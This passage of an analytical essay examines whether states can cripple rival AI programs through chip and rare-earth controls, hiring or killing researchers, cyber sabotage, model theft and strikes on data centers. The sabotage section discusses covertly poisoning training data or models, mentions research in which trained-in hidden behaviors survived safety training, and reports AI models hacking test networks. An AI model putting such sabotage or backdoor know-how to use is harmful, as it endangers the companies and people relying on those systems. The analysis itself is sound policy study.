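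China announced its widest measure on October 9, 2025, ten days after the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Goods made abroad would need a Chinese license if they contained more than a trace of certain Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. The measure nearly copied the American foreign direct product rule. At the end of the month, President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest rule for a year. The American suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended it. China kept its license requirements from April 2025 in place.

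The United States has responded to its shortage much as China did to its own, by spending public money on domestic production. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the country's only large rare-earth mine. New refineries and magnet plants take years to build, so the Chinese threat will last for a while, but it too will weaken with time.

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors, and China would probably lose more of its computing capacity in a long exchange of embargoes. But in the autumn of 2025, Beijing got an American rule suspended without winning such an exchange, while it was still short of chips.

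## Can a rival be disabled by taking its people?

Chips are no use to a program without people who know how to train models on them. A state can hire those people away from a rival, keep them from joining it, or kill them. States have tried all three against technical programs, usually delaying the programs rather than ending them.

### What leaves with a researcher

When a researcher quits, the laboratory keeps its chips, code, published methods and model weights. It loses the researcher's tacit knowledge, which is what they knew but had never written down. In AI, that includes a feel for which experiments are worth the compute and a memory of why an earlier training run failed. If the researcher led a team, the rest of the team may leave too.

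MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) and concluded that tacit knowledge matters so much that documents alone would not make it easy to build a bomb. If designers stopped training successors, the world could partly lose the invention. That would amount to removal, but it would require losing nearly everyone who could teach. If a country loses only some of its experts, the others can train replacements.

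A rough formula gives the delay from a smaller loss of staff. Suppose a laboratory's rate of progress falls by a fraction d when people leave, then climbs steadily back to normal over T months as replacements learn the job. The laboratory loses dT/2 months of work. If the people who left were a tenth of the staff but accounted for 30% of the progress, and recovery takes a year, the delay is 0.3 × 12 / 2, or 1.8 months.

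Unlike a shot in a truel, poaching also strengthens the company that does it, because the new employer gains much of what the old one loses.

### Poaching between companies

In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta ran the most expensive recruiting campaign in the field. It paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It then tried to hire researchers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Several OpenAI researchers accepted offers, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the new laboratory's chief scientist.

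OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but most of the work on it came before the departures. Better evidence that the departures didn't disable OpenAI is that it is still among the leading developers more than a year later. Apple fared worse. Ruoming Pang, the head of its foundation-model team, left for Meta in July 2025, and several colleagues also quit. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would build its next models on Google's Gemini. But Apple was already struggling before Pang left, so the departures can't fully explain its difficulties.

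A company that hires a rival's staff may keep them for less than a year, and not everyone Meta hired has stayed. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, joined Meta in October 2025 and was leaving by the following September. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant. Another researcher, Luke Metz, went from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI and then to Meta, both in 2026 (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026).

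Chinese laboratories lose people too. The technical report for DeepSeek's V4 model lists nearly 300 contributors and marks ten as having left, according to the news site TechNode (2026). At least five core researchers had left since the second half of 2025, from teams working on base models, reasoning, and image and text recognition. DeepSeek still released V4. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* names Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and DeepRoute.ai, all Chinese companies, as the new employers. These moves may have hurt DeepSeek, but China's AI program kept the researchers, and poaching can set back a state only if the researchers leave the country.

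### Where AI researchers train and work

The broadest data on researchers' movements come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* examined more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors with papers accepted in 2025. It counts a researcher as Chinese in origin if their first degree is from China.

| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
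|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Have a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin authors in the US for each US-origin author in China | 46 | 30 |

In these three years, China overtook the United States as the country where more researchers work. It did so mainly by training more researchers and keeping more of them at home, not by attracting Americans. The United States still gained a net 2,145 researchers from other countries in the 2025 sample, while China lost a net 1,729.

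The figures measure the supply of researchers better than they measure the strength of the leading laboratories. Many NeurIPS authors are students or professors, and frontier companies publish little of their most valuable work. The 2022 edition also used a much smaller sample.

Few established researchers seem to go back to China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions, drawn from a sample of 675 authors at the 2019 conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. But a single returnee can matter far more than the percentage suggests. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then founded Moonshot AI, one of China's leading laboratories.

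DeepSeek shows how much China can do with people who never left. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five major papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, so the United States had never had leverage over them through visas or jobs.

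The update also finds that 31 people appear on all seven papers, the same number the first study found on all five of its papers. Anyone on all seven must also be on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people unless the counting rules changed the list. That would mean DeepSeek's core stayed together through a year when every competitor knew about the company. But authorship doesn't prove employment, since the V4 paper credits people who had already left.

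American training did contribute. The 80 DeepSeek authors who had been affiliated with an American institution are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. Of all the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The Hoover Institution treats this as a failure of American retention, but the figure is weak evidence of one, because a sample of DeepSeek authors will consist mostly of people who work in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is a better test of how many leave, because it starts with researchers in America and follows them over time.

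### Visas and exit bans

The American program depends heavily on foreigners. In the 2019 sample, 27% of the researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China, compared with 31% from the United States. Losing all the Chinese-origin researchers would do far more damage than any poaching campaign could, and the American government would be more likely to cause that loss than the Chinese government.

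The US government has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come and stay. A 2020 proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Sheehan and Zhuang also describe long delays in renewing visas, searches of electronic devices at the border, and espionage cases that collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

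These measures may keep some secrets from reaching China, but they also leave more good researchers working there. Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, argues that closing off educational exchange risks weakening America's supply of talent more than it harms China. The Carnegie data fit this argument, since the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose by 12 percentage points in three years. But China's AI industry also had many more good jobs to offer by 2025, and the data don't show how much of the rise is due to visas.

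China, by contrast, has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants to recruit researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The 30-to-1 ratio in the Carnegie data suggests that these incentives haven't yet brought many researchers from America.

China is making it harder for its own AI experts to leave. The news site The Decoder reported that some prominent DeepSeek employees had been required to surrender their passports by 2025. In 2026 some top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) cites a late September Bloomberg report that the authorities had extended this requirement to the spouses and children of some founders and executives, even for short trips. The report described case-by-case approvals rather than a blanket ban, and it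 was unclear whether the requirement applied to the families of all restricted employees.

A wider regulation took effect on September 15, 2026. It lets Chinese authorities bar citizens from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026) describes the same power. China's immigration agency says ordinary travel will not be affected, according to the state-run Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

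Exit controls are a fairly effective defense against poaching, because a researcher who can't leave China can't take a job in California. But they may also deter some recruits, because a Chinese researcher in California who is considering a job in Beijing now has to wonder whether they could ever leave again.

### Mass departure

Russia lost many programmers after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and more left after the mobilization that September. In *Digital traces of brain drain* (2023), Johannes Wachs tracked software developers through their profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub. By November 2022, 11.1% of the Russian developers had listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of developers in similar countries nearby. Those who left had been more active than those who stayed, and more central to joint projects.

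Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, gave a similar figure that December. He said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the IT workforce, had left and not returned, but that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. If that was right, Russian employers had by then lost the work of only about 2% of the IT workforce. But a minister has reason to play such losses down, and people who settle abroad tend to find employers there. To keep others from leaving, the government offered IT workers cheap mortgages and deferment from military service.

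Russia is far from the frontier of AI today, but emigration is only one possible reason. The United States and its allies cut off advanced chips within days of the invasion, and Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022. Russia also had no leading AI laboratory before the war. Wachs could measure how many Russian developers left by comparing them with their neighbors, but no similar comparison can separate the effect of losing engineers from the effect of losing chips.

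The case of the Russian internet company Yandex shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. More than a thousand of its employees ended up in a separate company based in Amsterdam. Yandex continued to develop language models, and in 2025 it used the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen as the starting point for one of its best. Starting from existing weights saves both computing and expertise, so it's unclear which of them Yandex lacked. Open models can therefore partly make up for lost people as well as lost chips.

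An older case allows a cleaner comparison between losing people and losing buildings. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities in the 1930s, and Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings. The departments that lost many scientists were not the same ones that lost many buildings, so Fabian Waldinger could estimate each effect separately in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016). Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its research output by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings. In the long run, the bombed departments recovered fully, but those that had lost scientists did not.

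This is the best evidence that people are harder to replace than equipment. But it concerns single departments, and the dismissals removed many of the professors who would have trained and attracted the next generation. A rich AI company that loses a tenth of its staff can usually hire experienced people from its competitors within the year. A whole country that lost its best researchers and couldn't bring in others would be closer to the German departments, and the damage could outlast any AI race.

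### The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

Killing is the most extreme way to take a program's people. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins in Tehran killed four Iranian scientists and engineers linked to the nuclear program, and in November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the longtime head of its weapons research. Iran blamed Israel, which didn't publicly take responsibility. In June 2025, Israel openly killed more scientists as part of a twelve-day war. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died, which brings the total since 2010 to at least 19.

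The earlier killings didn't stop the program. Fereydoon Abbasi survived a bomb in November 2010 and within months was running Iran's atomic energy organization. Over the next few years, Iran installed thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Fakhrizadeh's killing in 2020 gave Iran's leaders a reason to speed up. Days later, parliament passed a law ordering more enrichment, and by April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The killings may still have slowed particular projects, but no one knows how fast the work would have gone without them.

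Israel hoped for more in June 2025 because it killed so many senior people at once, including Abbasi. Zarka said that losing the whole group had set the program back by "quite a number of years". Outside analysts were more doubtful. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialized in nuclear proliferation, told the Associated Press that the blueprints would survive and that the next generation of doctoral students could work things out. The effect of the deaths is hard to isolate because Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites in the same two weeks.

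Iran could train replacements because much of the knowledge was no longer confined to a few people. Its weapons researchers had kept extensive records, its universities teach nuclear physics and engineering, and the underlying science dates from the 1940s. The program also had thousands of employees. The small group that knew how to turn enriched uranium into a warhead was much more vulnerable, which is why Israel concentrated on it.

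No country's AI research depends on such a small group. If Carnegie's sample is representative, about 10,500 people working in China were authors at a single conference in 2025. Killing DeepSeek's 31 core authors would be a terrible crime and could set that company back badly, but Alibaba, Moonshot and the others would continue. Laboratories also change their methods every few months, so some tacit knowledge goes out of date quickly and a program has less old expertise to rebuild. And an attacker would have to expect retaliation.

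### When AI does the research

All these cases come from a time when only people could do research. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

If Claude's share of the work could continue without the people who left, losing a tenth of the researchers would reduce output by 7.4% instead of 10%, which is a small difference. If Claude did 90% of the work, the same loss would reduce output by only 1%, and an attacker would gain almost nothing by targeting staff. Copies of a model can start work the same day, while a new researcher may need months to become useful.

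This arithmetic underestimates the damage to the program if all the work still depends on a few people. Suppose AI systems run nearly all the experiments, but 20 senior researchers decide which directions to pursue and whether to trust the results. The company then needs fewer people, but each of them is harder to replace, and a rival would know whom to hire. On the other hand, AI systems leave written records of what they tried, so some of the knowledge that used to leave with a researcher would stay at the company for the remaining staff and the models to use.

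Using AI in place of people also takes compute, which China is short of. An American laboratory that loses researchers can run more copies of its best model, but a Chinese laboratory would have to take the chips for this from training or from its customers. For the next few years, China's program may therefore depend more on its people than America's does, which gives Beijing a practical reason to hold on to its researchers' passports. In both countries, the more research AI does, the more a program has to lose if someone sabotages its computers.

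## Can cyber sabotage stop an AI program?

No known cyberattack has ended a state's technical program. The best-documented attempt is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and it probably delayed Iran by a few months. AI companies have some weaknesses that Natanz didn't, and attacks became much cheaper in 2026. But the models that make attacks cheaper also help defenders.

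### What sabotage would cost

The simplest attack stops a training run. Companies already prepare for interruptions because large runs often fail. They regularly save a checkpoint, a full copy of the half-trained model, and resume from it after a failure. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, and the run still made progress more than 90% of the time. An attacker who only crashed a run would destroy just the work done since the last checkpoint.

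Making sure the intruder is gone takes much longer. After attackers wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, the company needed eleven days to restore its main internal network. A cyberattack in 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. An AI company might lose a similar amount of time if it had kept copies of its models and code where the attacker couldn't delete them.

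Damage to equipment lasts longer, since a checkpoint preserves the model but not the chips. After a blackout hit Natanz in April 2021, David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told The Intercept (2021) that the saboteurs probably wanted to destroy centrifuges rather than just cut the power. Workers can restore power quickly, but centrifuges that lose it suddenly may break. An AI company would notice failed chips at once, though it might blame a manufacturing defect. It could then move the training run to another site or continue with fewer chips.

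The hardest attack to notice is one that corrupts the model or its training data. The training run might finish on time but produce a model that is slightly worse than it should be or has a fault that appears only in certain situations. Engineers look for such problems by testing the model, repeating calculations and comparing the results with smaller runs. But ordinary mistakes produce the same symptoms, and chips sometimes miscalculate on their own.

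Backups help against corruption only if the company can find one made before the tampering. If the stored training data are also corrupt, a new training run will repeat the fault. Further training of the corrupted model may not remove the fault. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained hidden behaviors into models, and standard safety training failed to remove them. Where AI models do much of the research, a corrupted model could also pass faults to its successor through the code and data it produces.

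Suppose an attack comes to light on day 60 of a 100-day training run.

| What the attack did | What the company can do | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed the run | Resume from the last checkpoint | Perhaps an hour, plus the time to secure the network |
| Destroyed a fifth of the chips | Continue at 80% of the old speed | 10 days on this run, and more on later runs until new chips arrive |
| Corrupted the model from day 20 onward | Go back to the checkpoint from day 20 | 40 days, plus the investigation |

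At least one large AI company has already had a saboteur. ByteDance, the Chinese developer of TikTok, fired an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with model training. Social media posts claimed the intern had disrupted a cluster of 8,000 chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called these figures greatly exaggerated and later sued the intern for about $1.1 million.

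### What Stuxnet did to Natanz

Iran's Natanz plant enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, grouped into cascades of 164. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates an early version of Stuxnet to late 2007, and notes that it could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough to make the operators suspicious. Newer versions followed, and a Belarusian antivirus company found one in 2010. Until then, the plant's managers had blamed the damage on human error, according to Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025).

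The best evidence of the damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) concluded from their reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692, in late 2009 or early 2010. In the worst affected of the plant's three modules, 12 of 18 cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009. By November only six were, and by the end of January Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the other 12. Stuxnet is a reasonable but uncertain explanation, because up to a tenth of these centrifuges broke in a normal year and Albright and colleagues couldn't rule out a bad batch.

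Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose during the same period, from 80 to 120 kilograms a month according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. After February 2010 Iran had to feed in more uranium gas to produce each kilogram, which suggests that the centrifuges were working less efficiently. That November it briefly stopped enriching, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was the reason. Iran's stockpile still grew from 839 to 8,271 kilograms between 2008 and 2013.

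### How long was the delay?

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from no time to five years or more. Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company, thought it might have set Iran back by five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*. Ralph Langner, a security consultant who had analyzed the code, estimated a two-year setback in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013). Albright's institute wrote in early 2011 that the malware had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium, according to the news digest Daily Alert.

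Academics were more skeptical. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Jon Lindsay, 2013) concluded that Stuxnet caused a temporary slowdown at best. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) found no setback in the inspectors' data and argued that Iran may even have gained from the attack, because it protected its facilities better afterward and could work undisturbed while the rest of the world thought its program was in trouble.

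Sabotage can delay an enrichment plant without reducing its output, if output grows more slowly than it otherwise would have. Barzashka is right that Iran's output didn't fall, but the inspectors' counts allow a rough estimate of the time lost. About 30 cascades were enriching uranium in mid-2009, and only 23 or 24 from November 2009 through August 2010. By November 2010 Iran had about 1,000 more centrifuges running, roughly enough to make up for the six missing cascades. If Stuxnet caused the whole drop, the plant lost a fifth of its capacity for about a year, which is equivalent to a delay of two and a half months.

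The third module complicates this estimate because it contained up to 18 more cascades that Iran had installed but not started. If Stuxnet also kept them idle, the plant ran at half its potential that year and lost six months. A two-year delay looks too long, and a five-year delay is very hard to reconcile with the data.

Iran recovered quickly in part because its centrifuges broke so often that it had learned to make them faster than it lost them. Langner writes that in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. An AI company is unlikely to have more spare chips than working ones, since it can use every chip it gets. China, already short of chips, would find it especially hard to replace damaged ones.

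### Does a cyberattack work only once?

A common argument is that a cyberattack works only once, because malware depends on flaws in the target's software and using it may reveal them. The Cato Institute calls cyber weapons "effectively single-use tools" because the victim can usually find and repair whatever let the attacker in. In Lindsay and Kello's exchange *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay points out that once Stuxnet became public, security experts around the world gave Iran analysis and repairs for free.

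Natanz itself is a counterexample, at least to the strong version of this argument. Stuxnet attacked the plant for more than two years, in versions that damaged the centrifuges in different ways. Saboteurs reportedly also tampered with power equipment that Iran had bought in Turkey for a smaller plant on the site. The blackout of 2021 followed. Repairing a flaw closes one way in, but an attacker with enough money and patience can look for another. Victims are also slow to make repairs. Lindsay notes that Iran had left default passwords in place and hadn't fixed flaws that were already public.

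Discovery does hurt the attacker. Once Stuxnet was found, it could no longer do damage in secret, and Iran became more careful. Iran also retaliated with cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Aramco.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen discusses, sees a more general limit. He argues that attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control, so most operations end up too slow, too weak or too unreliable to achieve much. Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, replies that the effects of repeated attacks can add up. If each attack stops work for ten days and a new one succeeds every fifty days, the victim loses a fifth of its time. That degradation would hurt as much as an embargo that cut progress to 80% of its normal rate. Whether an attacker can keep it up depends on how hard it is to find each new way in.

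### AI makes attacks cheaper

This cost fell sharply in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small simulated company network run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. A later version also broke into the institute's simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That test is closer to what an attacker would need to do to damage equipment.

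The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers reviewed its security and didn't plant any way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, never did. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost was $168. The institute admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it, as AFP reported in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

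The test was easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions. The missing safeguards matter least, because a state could use its own model without safeguards. The lack of a security team matters more, because a leading AI company has people and software looking for intruders.

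Better-protected targets still resist attacks by AI models. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite" (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

Stuxnet's creators needed detailed knowledge of the Iranian plant as well as a way in. Corrupting a training run unnoticed would require similar knowledge of how the target company trains its models, and getting it might require an insider. The $168 is therefore not directly comparable to the $300 million that the Bush administration reportedly approved for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program.

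A state without a leading AI company may soon have such tools. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by six to ten months in 2025, and by less in early 2026. It cautions that open models may not match the more recent jumps as quickly. If they do, the weakest player in a truel will also be able to launch cyberattacks.

### AI also helps the defense

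A company can use the same models to attack its own network and fix the holes they find. At the median cost of the Zero Energy runs, a company could do this every day for about $61,000 a year, though a real network would probably cost more to search. Defenders also know how their systems fit together, and they can read their own code and take a machine offline when something looks wrong. But they have to close nearly every hole, because an attacker needs only a few.

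Whoever gets the best model first has an advantage, and American companies have so far been able to give that advantage to defenders. In August 2026, days after delaying Astra's release because of its hacking ability, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). The British government has tried frontier models in its own cyber defense (*When AI Leaves the Lab*). Even so, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's cybersecurity agency told organizations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

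A company can also cut its training cluster off from the internet. Staff then bring in data and software only after checking them, and send results out by a single guarded route. This blocks remote intruders, but it slows research and can't protect a model that has to answer customers online. Even an isolated system can be infected. Stuxnet reached the control systems at Natanz, which had no internet connection, perhaps because employees unknowingly carried it in.

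### The attacker may not know whether it worked

An attacker who covertly sabotages an AI program may never find out whether it worked, unlike the players in a truel, who all see whether a shot hit. Experts still disagree about how much damage Stuxnet did, even though international inspectors were counting the centrifuges. No inspectors count failed training runs at AI companies, and if the target is an isolated cluster, the malware may have no way to send data back to the attacker.

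Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that its sabotage of a rival's training run worked, and the rival's next model is disappointing. If 80% of sabotaged runs produce disappointing models, but so do 40% of normal runs, the attacker can raise its estimate only to 67%. A spy inside the rival company could tell the attacker more, but the company may not know what went wrong.

More damage would make the result more obvious, but the victim would then be more likely to notice and start repairs. Stuxnet's creators chose secrecy. Langner thinks they deliberately held back when they could have destroyed far more centrifuges, and Lindsay argues that the need for stealth limited what they could attempt. The need for secrecy also makes sabotage a poor basis for threats, because describing an attack in advance helps the victim prevent it.

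This uncertainty is dangerous for a state that plans its next move around the effect of its sabotage. If it wrongly believes it has delayed its rival by six months, it may slow down to make its own models safer and lose the lead it thought it had. It may also attack again and risk exposure because it wrongly believes the sabotage failed, when it had already gained the time it needed.

### Stealing a model

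An intruder could also copy the model weights. Wildeford and Delaney thought, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. AI companies have since tightened their security. The weights of a leading model are a very large file, so a company can make theft slower and easier to notice by limiting how fast data leaves its systems. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was doing this.

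If China is seven months behind and steals the best American model on the day it is finished, it immediately has a model that it would otherwise have needed seven months to match. The American company still has its weights, chips, staff and training data, and starts on the next model as planned. Unless China can steal that one too, the gap will begin to open again, though China can use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

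A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that theft is still a way of maiming a rival, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft does narrow the gap, and if the leader was close to lock-in, that might be enough to prevent it. But in a truel, sabotage that delays the leader by seven months helps both of its rivals, while theft helps only the thief and leaves the third player further behind. A state that could do either might well prefer to steal, as long as it had enough data centers to run what it stole.

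## What happened when data centers were bombed?

A kinetic strike, meaning an attack with weapons such as drones, missiles or bombs, is much easier to notice than a corrupted training run. Until 2026, people could mostly only guess how far one would set back a data center's owner. That year Iran hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and Ukraine hit those of Russia's Yandex. Both companies got most of their customers running again long before they could repair the sites, largely by moving the work elsewhere.

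### Amazon in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. Each zone has its own power and cooling and is far enough from the others that a fire or flood shouldn't reach two zones. Customers can keep copies of their data in several zones, or pay to keep them in several regions.

In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). In April the Bahrain region lost a second zone and went offline. Iran's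 Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

On September 15, six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. It promised an update on the UAE in the coming months and one on Bahrain in early 2027, when the Bahrain region will have been down for about nine months.

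Amazon's customers recovered much faster than its damaged data centers. AWS said that most customers had set up again in its other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Amazon runs dozens of regions around the world and plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A few weeks before the September announcement, it announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana. The strikes had no visible effect on the American AI program, whose best models kept improving all year.

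### Three strikes on Yandex

Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centers before Ukraine attacked Russian ones. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, an explainer from an independent Russian news site, links to a September report that Russia was calling its attacks a "mandatory digital detox". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes Ukraine's October strikes as retaliation. A player hit in a truel is eliminated, but Ukraine could still strike back after losing data centers.

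The first drones hit Yandex's data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7. Ukraine struck Kaluga, Yandex's largest site, the next night and Vladimir on the night of October 10. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and Kaluga lost several modules, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Ukraine had hit three of Yandex's six large data centers in four days.

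Russians couldn't call taxis, make payments or read their email. Banks, shops and news sites that rented Yandex's servers also went down, and The Insider found disruptions in at least six countries. Yandex asked its cloud customers to arrange backup capacity with three competitors, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud. It also made agreements with those companies to speed up the transfers.

Some services returned within hours of the third strike. Search, maps, taxis and email were partly working again on October 11, but Yandex could not yet say when users of its payment service could access their money, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on October 29 that the key functions of every service were back. By December 2, users could again access 99.99% of files on Yandex Disk, the company's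 online storage service, according to Vedomosti.

| What Yandex got back | Date | Time since the first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Search, maps, taxis and email, in part | October 11 | 3 days |
| Key functions of all services | October 29 | 3 weeks |
| 97.16% of customer data in Yandex Cloud | November 10 | 5 weeks |
| 99.99% of files on Yandex Disk | December 2 | 8 weeks |

The other 2.84% of the cloud customers' data is gone. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss could be about 100,000 terabytes. Yandex blamed critical damage to equipment and the customers' failure to keep backups on its platform. It said customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. It suits Yandex to put some of the responsibility on the customers, but its explanation is consistent with what happened to Amazon's customers, who lost only what they had kept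 in a single place.

### Did the supercomputers survive?

Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers called Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin. All three were at sites that Ukraine struck, the first two at Sasovo and the third at Vladimir. They run on Nvidia's A100, an American chip from 2020 that Russia can't easily replace.

A week after the first strike, the science news site T-invariant interviewed four computing specialists, who were all convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza republished the article in English as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The specialists worried mainly that the cooling system had spread soot. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which fans draw in through filters and push past the circuit boards, so smoke from a fire in another part of the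 building could have carried soot into the machines. Soot conducts electricity and can cause a short circuit if it settles between two contacts, and other products of the fire can corrode the metal. T-invariant estimated that cleaning the machines could take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

On October 26 Yandex commented on the supercomputers for the first time, saying that the strikes had not damaged them and that it had moved all three and was setting them up at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). If this is true, the specialists were badly wrong. They had reasoned from how the buildings are cooled, without inspecting the machines.

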